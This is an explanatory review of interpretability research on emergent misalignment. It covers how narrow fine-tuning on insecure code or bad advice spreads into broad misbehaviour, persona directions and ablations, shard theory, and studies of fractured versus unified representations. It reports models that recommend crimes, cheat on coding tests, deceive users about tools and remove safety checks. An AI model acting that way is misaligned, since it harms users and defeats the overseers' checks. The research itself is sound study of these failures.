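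The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining on another subject mainly suppresses the spread of misbehaviour beyond code, while retraining on the original subject does more to undo the first fine-tuning. The broad misbehaviour and the tendency to write insecure code may therefore have partly separate causes, even though the same training produced both.

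### One direction or several

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets converge on nearly the same direction in activation space. They found it by subtracting a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. According to Nadaf, the directions from different models had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. In one model, they tested the direction computed at layer 24. Removing it at every layer reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it only at layer 24 reduced them to 4%. Removing the same direction also eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two models trained on other data.

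Soligo and colleagues warn that the success of one direction doesn't rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions. Wang and colleagues note that Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for specific kinds of misalignment. As with the diagonal in P, removing one direction can end a behaviour in every context because several signals meet in that direction. All the models also started from the same weights, so their agreement doesn't show that independently trained networks would converge.

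Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found much less overlap in Qwen2.5-32B among the directions for insecure code and for bad medical, financial and sports advice. They first rescaled the activations to vary equally in every direction, which stops a few highly variable directions from making unrelated ones look alike.

| Pair of directions | Cosine after rescaling |
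|---|---|
| Code and medical | 0.27 |
| Medical and financial | 0.12 |
| Code and sports | 0.11 |
| Medical and sports | 0.10 |
| Financial and sports | 0.04 |
| Code and financial | 0.03 |

The financial and sports directions had a cosine of 0.57 without the rescaling. Noise can't explain the low values in the table, since repeating the code fine-tuning from different random starts gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the domains share part of a subspace, but each uses a largely distinct direction within it.

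Their ablation results are consistent with this. Removing the direction for bad medical advice from a model trained on that advice reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing the code direction from the same model did not eliminate the misalignment. This conflicts with the successful transfers that Soligo and colleagues reported, but the models differed in size and training, so each result could be right for the models tested.

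Similar directions could still come from different components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, checked this in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, each fine-tuned on a different kind of harmful advice. For every eligible attention head, they measured how far its fine-tuned output pushed the original model towards the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Haseeb and Tahir then gave each version's top five heads the outputs they would have had in the original model:

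| Training data | Misaligned answers before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

They also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one version to another. On average, the donor's heads restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap alone. But the final tests used only nine prompts, and the fixed answers came from the medical version, which may have made the three versions look more alike. The misalignment that remained shows that these heads aren't the whole cause.

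### Finding the subspace before the misalignment

If a direction is found by comparing a misaligned model's bad and good answers, fine-tuning could have created it rather than drawn on it. Removing the direction might stop the behaviour in either case, so doing so wouldn't show where the direction came from. Nadaf therefore extracted a subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any misaligned version existed, and did not change it afterwards.

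The model read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the words of the response were identical, the difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking. Nadaf did this for code and for medical, financial and sports advice, and kept four directions for each. If the columns of U and V are the directions for two domains, their overlap is

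overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / 4

which is 1 if the two subspaces are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The average overlap was 0.513, compared with 0.00078 expected for random subspaces of the model's 5,120 dimensions. Nadaf also extracted a subspace for style, such as formal or casual writing, and found that about 82% of the persona subspace lay outside it.

Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the model before fine-tuning also produced misaligned answers, and stronger additions produced more of them, up to 45.4%. A random vector of the same size had no such effect.

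Because of this order, Nadaf could not have fitted the subspace to the misalignment it was meant to explain. Together with the successful additions, this makes it likely that the original model already had something capable of producing broad misalignment, though there may be other routes. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment went away. The subspace seems to matter more for forming the misalignment than for expressing it.

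A more serious problem is that the ablation during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Its score for following the narrow training fell from 0.902 to 0.000, so there was no learned behavior to spread. Nadaf acknowledges that the ablation may have removed the capacity to represent any bad character, and that the score for narrow learning was not independent of the score for alignment. The random control also matched the number of dimensions but not how much the model used them.

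### Evidence about the author or a side effect

Nadaf compares two explanations for why the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread. On the inference account, the training examples are evidence about what kind of author is writing. The model revises its representation of the author, and because it uses this representation everywhere, all its answers change. On the accumulation account, training makes whatever changes help with the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect other behaviour, as the change to c did in network P.

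If bad examples are evidence about the author, the same amount of bad data should be stronger evidence when it covers several subjects. Nadaf measured how much training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, in nats (natural-log units). Bad data spread over four subjects raised it by 12.6 nats more than adding together the weight changes from four separate fine-tunes. But harmless data from four subjects raised it by 115.2 nats, compared with 128.2 for the bad data. When Nadaf also took into account the probability of good answers, the comparison with the added weight changes reversed.

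The models' actual answers supported the inference account less than these probabilities did. The four-subject model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for the single-subject models, but the difference could have been chance. In Nadaf's fine-tunes on code, the insecure versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found. I think the experiments are better evidence for a shared persona representation than for the claim that training works by inference about an author. A shared representation could exist even if most of the change during training were a side effect.

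### When the same data do not spread

The training method can determine whether a trait spreads beyond the training task. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and adds a change to each table of weights. A number called the rank limits how many independent directions that change can have. The LoRA version gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and the fully fine-tuned version 0.3%, which is close to the level expected from noise. Among LoRA versions, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64.

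Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a restricted change uses the existing persona as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning is flexible enough to build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code. This can't be a general rule about full fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned. They think such advice is closer to the broad persona to begin with. A failure to spread doesn't prove that two contexts lack a shared representation, because the training may not have used one that exists.

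Trying to keep the persona out of training can also increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona direction from the activations of a 7-billion-weight model while training it on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs, whereas subtracting random directions left it at or below its usual level.

Steering differs from Nadaf's ablation in a way that could explain their seemingly contradictory results. Suppose the activation's value along the persona direction is 2, which also suits the training data. Ablation always sets the value to 0, so training can't compensate by changing it beforehand. Steering away with strength 4 lowers the value to −2, and training can compensate by raising the original value to 6. When the steering stops, the value remains 6. Drake and Eberstadt give this kind of overcompensation as their explanation.

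### A persona or the loss of personas

Misbehaviour might also spread because the model becomes worse at keeping characters distinct. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested this in four model families by comparing the original models with versions trained on secure or insecure code. Each model played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and answered each of 30 questions about morality ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5.

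After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 73% of its answers, compared with 19% originally and 48% after training on secure code. The measured consistency of repeated answers by the same character also fell, by an average of 75% after insecure code and by 60% after secure code, so most of the instability may come from fine-tuning in general. None of the models became detectably worse on a test of general knowledge.

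Costa and Vicente also examined the activations of Qwen3-235B as it read descriptions of 1,000 characters. They estimated how many directions distinguish the characters with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th of a set of perpendicular directions. Four directions with a variance of 1 each give a ratio of 16/4 = 4. Dividing the same total as 3, 1, 0 and 0 lowers the ratio to 16/10 = 1.6. Moving every character by the same amount towards a toxic one would leave the ratio unchanged. In the insecure version, the ratio at the last layer was 10.5% below the original, a fall about 7 percentage points larger than in the secure version. But averaged over all 94 layers, the two versions differed by about half a percentage point.

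This is modest evidence, from one model with one training run for each kind of code. Costa and Vicente present it as a complement to the toxic persona account, since training could both move the model towards a bad character and blur the differences between characters. But if training merges representations that used to be separate, spread is evidence of how many representations the network has after training, not how many were in the original network that researchers set out to study. Nadaf's additions to the original model avoid this problem because they involve no training.

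### Goals, traits and shards

A model that recommends crimes might have a goal, meaning an outcome that it represents and chooses its actions to bring about. It might instead have a trait or persona, such as recklessness, that affects how it acts in many situations without aiming at anything in particular. Such a trait would be a multi-track disposition, one that shows itself in several ways. Or the model might have several tendencies, each tied to certain contexts.

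Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the third idea in 2022 as shard theory, which began as an account of human values. A shard is a set of computations that past rewards have strengthened and that becomes active in situations like those where the rewards occurred. A child who has enjoyed juice might at first reach for it only when they see it, and later learn to plan ways of getting it. On this theory, an agent's values consist of many shards that together influence its decisions, and the agent doesn't need a single goal.

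| Reading | What narrow fine-tuning should do | What intervention should do |
|---|---|---|
| One represented goal | Make the model pursue the same outcome elsewhere, by whatever means suit the situation | Replacing the goal should redirect plans in every context |
| A shared trait or persona | Spread a manner of acting, even where the actions serve no common outcome | Changing the persona should change many behaviours together |
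| Context-bound tendencies | Change behaviour mainly where the same tendency becomes active | Removing one tendency should leave others intact |

Researchers have tested the second row most directly. Steering with the toxic persona latent and adding Nadaf's subspace both changed behaviour across many topics, as a shared persona predicts. Different latents produced different misbehaviours, which fits a family of related traits better than one trait.

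The spread of misalignment from code to crime is evidence against tendencies that stay strictly within their subject. It is weaker evidence against shard theory, which allows a shard to be active in many contexts. Some results fit context-bound tendencies quite well. Retraining on health advice removed most of the broad misalignment but less of the insecure coding. Drake and Eberstadt found that one model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time in the plain text format used for training, but 2.1% in its usual chat format. To test shard theory properly, researchers would have to say in advance which contexts share a shard, because otherwise the theory could fit almost any pattern of spread.

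None of these experiments tests for a single represented goal. Most score separate replies to questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and a villainous character could answer these without planning anything. Wang and colleagues came closer with models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. These scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more likely to deceive users about tools they couldn't access and to remove safety checks. A goal of appearing successful could explain both changes, but so could a general tendency to cut corners. Steering didn't separate the two behaviours, since a latent for descriptions of crimes and a latent for deception each increased both. The crime latent had the largest effect on the removal of safety checks, and the deception latent had the second-largest effect on deception about tools.

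A better test would use situations where a goal and a trait lead to different actions. Suppose a model has learned to give bad financial advice, and a user says he always does the opposite of what it recommends. If the model's goal is for users to lose money, it should now recommend sound investments. If it has a reckless persona, it should keep recommending bad ones. If the bad advice depends on the usual format of a request for advice, this unusual request might not trigger it. Researchers could then look for an internal state that distinguishes the goal of users losing money from the goal of users gaining it, swap one for the other, and check whether the advice changes correctly both for this user and for one who follows the model's recommendations.

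## How training produces shared or divided representations

Fine-tuning can reuse a representation the model already has or build a new one. Training from scratch can similarly produce one shared representation or several separate ones. For example, a network that has to handle truth in both geography and ethics could learn one hidden number for both (network S) or one for each (network P). Accuracy doesn't favour either network, but other features of training can favour one over the other.

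### Pressures on a small network

A hidden layer with only one unit can implement S but not P. Training can also favour sharing when the layer has enough units for either. Weight decay, a common part of training, penalises the sum of the squared weights. In S, h2 is always 0, so its output weight can be 0 too, which leaves three weights of 1 and a sum of 3. P needs four weights of 1, for a sum of 4. S needs fewer weights only because both contexts require the same operation on t, so its advantage depends on common structure in the data as well as on the penalty.

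The order of learning also affects whether contexts share a representation. Suppose a network has learned context A first, so the output weight of h1 has grown to 1 while that of h2 is still 0.1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Strengthening the connection from B's input slot to h1 changes the output ten times as much as strengthening the one to h2. The connection to h1 therefore grows ten times as fast at the start, and B mostly reuses h1. If the output weights were equal, both connections would grow equally fast and training would not favour reuse.

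Shortcuts make a network more likely to divide a capability among several representations. A rule that fits only some inputs can lower the error early in training, and once the network gets those inputs right, there is little pressure to replace the rule with a general one. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites work on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. One of its rules applied only if someone had just played square A4 and squares B4 and C4 were occupied. A network may need many such rules to match one general rule. Later training can also divide a representation that was shared earlier. For example, chat training seems to move the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods.

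### Two networks for one skull

Kumar and colleagues think that training a network towards a fixed objective usually produces divided representations. According to their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, such a network tends to be both fractured and entangled. It is fractured if separate pieces do the same job in different contexts, such as one piece that adds in calculus and another that adds in physics. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has a single function for each key capability and keeps independent capabilities apart. In these terms, S is unified and P is fractured, and neither is entangled because each does only one thing.

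Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by taking every point's x and y coordinates and distance from the centre, and returning a colour. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the site produced the next generation by randomly altering the parents' networks, sometimes adding units or connections. One lineage eventually produced a picture of a skull. The researchers call this search open-ended because it had no fixed target.

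They rewrote the skull network in a standard layered form that performs exactly the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull at every point of a 256 × 256 picture. The two networks produce skulls that look the same. Because the picture covers every input the network has to handle, each hidden unit's activation over all inputs can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show an irregular patchwork, with no symmetry before the output layer.

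A network can draw a symmetrical picture using either shared or separate representations of the two sides. A unit that computes a bell curve centred on x = 0 has the same value at 0.5 and −0.5, so anything later layers build from it is the same on both sides. A pair of units could also produce a symmetrical picture if one output x on the right and 0 on the left, the other output −x on the left and 0 on the right, and the network added them together. The two sides would then have separate vehicles, as in P. Doubling the output weight of the bell-curve unit changes both sides of the picture, while doubling that of one unit in the pair changes only one side.

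Kumar and colleagues tested this on the real networks by sweeping one weight at a time through a range of values. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. Most changes left the skull recognisable and symmetrical. In the trained network, changing a weight almost always broke the symmetry and distorted the picture. They found similar contrasts for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem without changing the rest, while in the trained network a weight that changed the apple's size also changed the stem. The published examples are the best ones from each network, but the full set of sweeps is also public.

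Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network is just as orderly along directions that don't line up with single units. They redrew its activations along the directions of greatest variation, and the pictures became only slightly tidier. They also changed the weights along random directions and found the same contrast as before. These results make a hidden linear order unlikely, though they can't rule out every other way of describing the activations.

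The sweeps are a less direct test of sharing than they seem. Picbreeder altered weights at random and its visitors chose which of the resulting pictures to keep, so the process favoured networks that respond well to such changes. Gradient descent rewarded only a match with the target. Also, as in S, changing one input connection can affect a single context even when the contexts share a vehicle. The pictures of hidden units are better evidence, because a vehicle shared by the two sides should show up as a symmetrical pattern before the last layer.

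Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the order in which features appeared. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, before the image resembled a face, so later features could build on it. Training by gradient descent targeted the finished skull from the start, and the network learned its two sides separately. In earlier work by Woolley and Stanley, networks evolved with Picbreeder images as explicit targets were larger than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters, not just gradient descent.

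### From skulls to language models

Kumar and colleagues compare the skull to everything a language model does, since both cover a network's whole range of inputs. However, their network was trained on one skull, while a language model is trained on addition in many settings. They suggest that a network trained on many skulls might learn a single representation of symmetry, and leave this for future experiments. Transformers also differ from simple layered networks in ways that could make a shared representation more or less likely.

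Kumar and colleagues' examples from language models are behavioural. GPT-3 added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly in three tries out of three, but answered 10 instead of 9 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed on the same task with words. They conclude that the models used different procedures for different kinds of object. But a model with one procedure for adding could also fail on animals if it read their quantities less reliably, so the errors don't show whether the division is in how the model adds or in how it reads the quantities.

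A correct answer doesn't prove that a model uses a single representation either. GPT-4 got the animals right, but it could have merged several procedures or learned enough separate ones to cover the question. Kumar and colleagues accept both possibilities. Some of the evidence from inside language models is more favourable to sharing, such as the latents for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku that also work in astronomical tables and journal citations. The skull example therefore shows that ordinary training can divide what one representation could handle, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a large model.

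### Rewarding regular activations

If training favours division by default, perhaps a different objective could favour unity. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried this with a second network they call a unified factored organizer. (Two of the four authors also worked on the skull study.) The organizer is an autoencoder that compresses the main network's activations into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. The main network trains to minimise

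task error + λ × reconstruction error

so it has to solve the task with activations that are easy to compress. Sheppard and colleagues first rescale the activations to a fixed spread, since otherwise the main network could reduce the reconstruction error just by shrinking them. They also train the organizer only on the activations it already reconstructs best, so that it doesn't adapt to the irregular ones.

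On the Picbreeder butterfly, the hidden units became more regular and more often symmetrical. However, the results varied with the random start, and the butterfly's small body came out slightly worse. In one version, many hidden units had nearly the same regular pattern. Regular activations can evidently be redundant, so they are not enough for a unified representation.

The second task was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. For example, 3 ÷ 2 = 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. There are 9,312 problems, and Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of them. Transformers usually memorise the training problems quickly and learn to solve the others only much later, a delay known as grokking. The table gives the median number of training steps before the transformer solved 99% of the other half. All these runs used weight decay. With weight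 decay but no organizer, the transformer took 98,000 steps.

| What the organizer compressed | Trained on the best-reconstructed activations | Trained on all activations | Random and never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| Each MLP unit across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |
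| A layer's MLP units on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |

Without weight decay or an organizer, the transformer needed about 1.26 million steps. The fastest organizer reduced this to 11,000, but two of its eight runs never succeeded, and another version succeeded in only one of eight. These counts exclude the work of training the organizer, whose settings Sheppard and colleagues chose by trial and error. Even a random organizer helped in some versions, so part of the benefit probably comes from having to compress rather than from anything the organizer learned.

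Neither experiment measures how many representations a network uses. P's hidden activation is two numbers, so an organizer with room for two numbers, like the one in the division experiments, could reconstruct it perfectly. The division results are good evidence that compressible activations can speed up generalisation, but weaker evidence that the resulting networks are unified.

Sheppard and colleagues also suggest that the amount of data may explain why language models look unified on some topics and fractured on others. With few examples, many functions fit the data, including fractured ones. They cite Morris and colleagues, who argue that language models memorise until the dataset is large enough relative to the model, and only then start to generalise. If so, adding capacity without adding data could delay the formation of shared representations, as the argument from limited capacity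 would predict.

### Ten dimensions instead of 242

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Transformers learn factored representations*. Their data come from several hidden processes, or factors. They call a network's representation factored if it tracks each factor in its own subspace, at right angles to the others.

Suppose a hidden process can be in one of three states. Someone who can't see the state has a probability for each, and since the three must add up to 1, two numbers are enough to record them. Two such processes have nine joint states, which take eight numbers to track together. Tracking the processes separately takes only 2 + 2 = 4. If factor n needs dₙ probabilities, the counts are

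joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

Each additional process multiplies the size of a joint representation but only adds to the size of a factored one. Tracking the processes separately loses no information if they are independent given what the observer has seen, because the probability of any combination is then the product of the separate probabilities.

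Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on five processes, each with a three-dimensional state, so the joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10. Each token stood for one of 432 combinations of the processes' outputs, and nothing in a token such as "347" revealed its parts. Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. After training, 11 did, whereas the joint representation would need 135 to reach the same 95%. The subspaces for the five processes were also close to perpendicular. The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, but models with 480 gave similar results.

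They then made factoring less accurate by replacing some tokens with random ones. A genuine token carries information about all five processes and a random one carries none, so an observer who can't tell them apart forms linked beliefs about the processes. Tracking each process separately discards those links. Even so, at every noise level the transformers first compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded, which improved their predictions. Simpler recurrent networks also used a number of dimensions closer to the factored count than to the joint one, though the match was less clean in wider networks.

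Most of Shai and colleagues' evidence concerns whether a model represents different things separately, not whether it represents the same thing only once, so they disagree with Kumar and colleagues less than it appears. Every token involves all five processes, so no process appears in a separate context where the model might learn a second copy of it, as it could with addition in calculus and physics. The dimension count is some evidence against duplication, since a second copy of a process in new directions would add two dimensions, but the remaining 5% of the variation could contain small copies. The data also came from processes that the researchers had made separable, and ordinary text may not divide so cleanly.

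### What training on images changed

Changing the data can make a shortcut stop working. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, gave a 12-layer transformer descriptions such as "red circle" and "green triangle", told it which item went with each shape, and asked for the item that went with a colour. After training on lists of at most eight objects, the model was perfect on lists of that length but averaged 37.2% on longer ones. They then trained it on the same task with images instead of descriptions, and finally on a mixture of 20% images and 80% text. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, although it had still seen no more than eight objects at a time.

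Buzeta and colleagues used Gur-Arieh and colleagues' swap and found that the text-only model relied almost entirely on an object's place in the list. After training on images, the model mostly matched content, which they call symbolic binding (Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it lexical). Buzeta and colleagues suggest that images discouraged the positional shortcut because a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture. The symbolic mechanism persisted when text was reintroduced.

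Another possible explanation is that the model improved simply because images take up many tokens and so exposed it to a wider range of positions. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues inserted meaningless tokens between the pairs in the text. Accuracy on longer lists reached 57.5%, and binding remained mostly positional. Images and meaningless tokens together raised accuracy to 83.6%. A wider range of positions therefore explains only some of the gain. They leave open which other property of images matters.

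The same kind of training didn't always produce the same circuit. In some models, the token for a shape gained information about the shape's colour, and the model then used the colour to find the item. Other models used the colour in the question to find the shape, then used the shape to find the item. The circuit depended on the network that encoded the images and even on the random initialisation.

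Three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models showed a similar shift. The ratio of symbolic to positional binding was higher in each vision version than in its text-only counterpart:

| Generation | Text only | With vision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

The first two differences are small, and the versions may differ in more than their exposure to images, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the cause. It shows that training on new data can lead a network to use a more general mechanism for an old task. It doesn't establish that text and images share the same internal representation, which could be tested with an interchange intervention between a text input and an image input.

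### Words, classes and their combinations

"Walk" can be a noun or a verb. A model might represent the verb by adding something for "walk" to something for verbs in general, or it might also have something specific to "walk" as a verb. To study when each happens, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, built artificial languages with 60 words, four classes and 400 contexts. Four effects determine which token is likely to come next:

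- the item effect, which a word has in every class;
- the class effect, which all words in a class share;
- the interaction effect, which is specific to one word in one class;
- the context effect, which comes from the surroundings and is independent of the word and its class.

Each token's score is a weighted sum:

score = w_item · item + w_class · class + w_int · interaction + w_ctx · context

and a higher score makes the token more probable. The first three weights could be 0, 0.5, 1 or 2, and the context weight 0.5, 2 or 6. Houghton and colleagues then rescaled the four weights so that their squares added up to 1. Raising one weight therefore reduced the relative strength of the others without making the language more predictable overall.

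They trained networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 256 units on these languages, then averaged the hidden activations for each word in each class. They split every average into four parts:

M(word, class) = overall mean + item part + class part + interaction part

The item part is the word's average across classes minus the overall mean, the class part is the class's average across words minus the overall mean, and the interaction part is what remains. Each part's share is its squared length divided by the sum of the three squared lengths.

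This calculation also distinguishes the toy networks if we treat t as the word and the context as its class. Network M carries t in one shared entry plus one entry specific to each context.

| Network | Item share | Class share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| P | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The item share is one half even in P, which shares nothing between contexts at the hidden layer. A large item share therefore does not by itself establish a shared vehicle, and we need to compare it with the interaction share.

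In the artificial languages, each part's share rose with the weight of the corresponding effect. In networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with 0, the interaction had a larger share in wider layers and the item a smaller one, while the class share hardly changed. The parts also lay in more separate directions in wider layers. This fits the idea that limited capacity forces reuse, but the narrowest networks also predicted the language much less accurately, so some of the interaction was missing because they had not learned it.

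ReLU networks sometimes represented an interaction between item and class, a component specific to their combination, even when the language had none. Suppose a unit adds an item value of 1 or −1 to a class value of 1 or −1. The sums are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and the ReLU turns −2 into 0. Changing the class value from −1 to 1 then raises the output by 2 if the item value is 1 but doesn't change it if the item value is −1, so the effects no longer add. Networks without ReLU units can't produce this interaction. In the widest ReLU networks it was small, with a median share of 0.0056, but it was detectable in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

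Houghton and colleagues applied the same calculation to six pretrained language models with 125 million to 1.4 billion weights, using 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs. The item share was between 0.66 and 0.85 and the interaction share between 0.10 and 0.24, so these models look more like M than like S or P. The interaction share was close to zero at the first layer and grew with depth. It was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.09, for nouns used as subjects and objects.

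They also removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general and trained a new probe for each word. In the largest models, these probes still distinguished a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90% to 94% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore carry information about word class both in a direction that words share and in directions that vary from word to word.

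Extra width had separated the parts in the artificial ReLU networks, but in all six pretrained models the parts overlapped more than expected by chance, and by a larger factor in the wider models. A small network's response to extra capacity may therefore be a poor guide to what happens in a language model.
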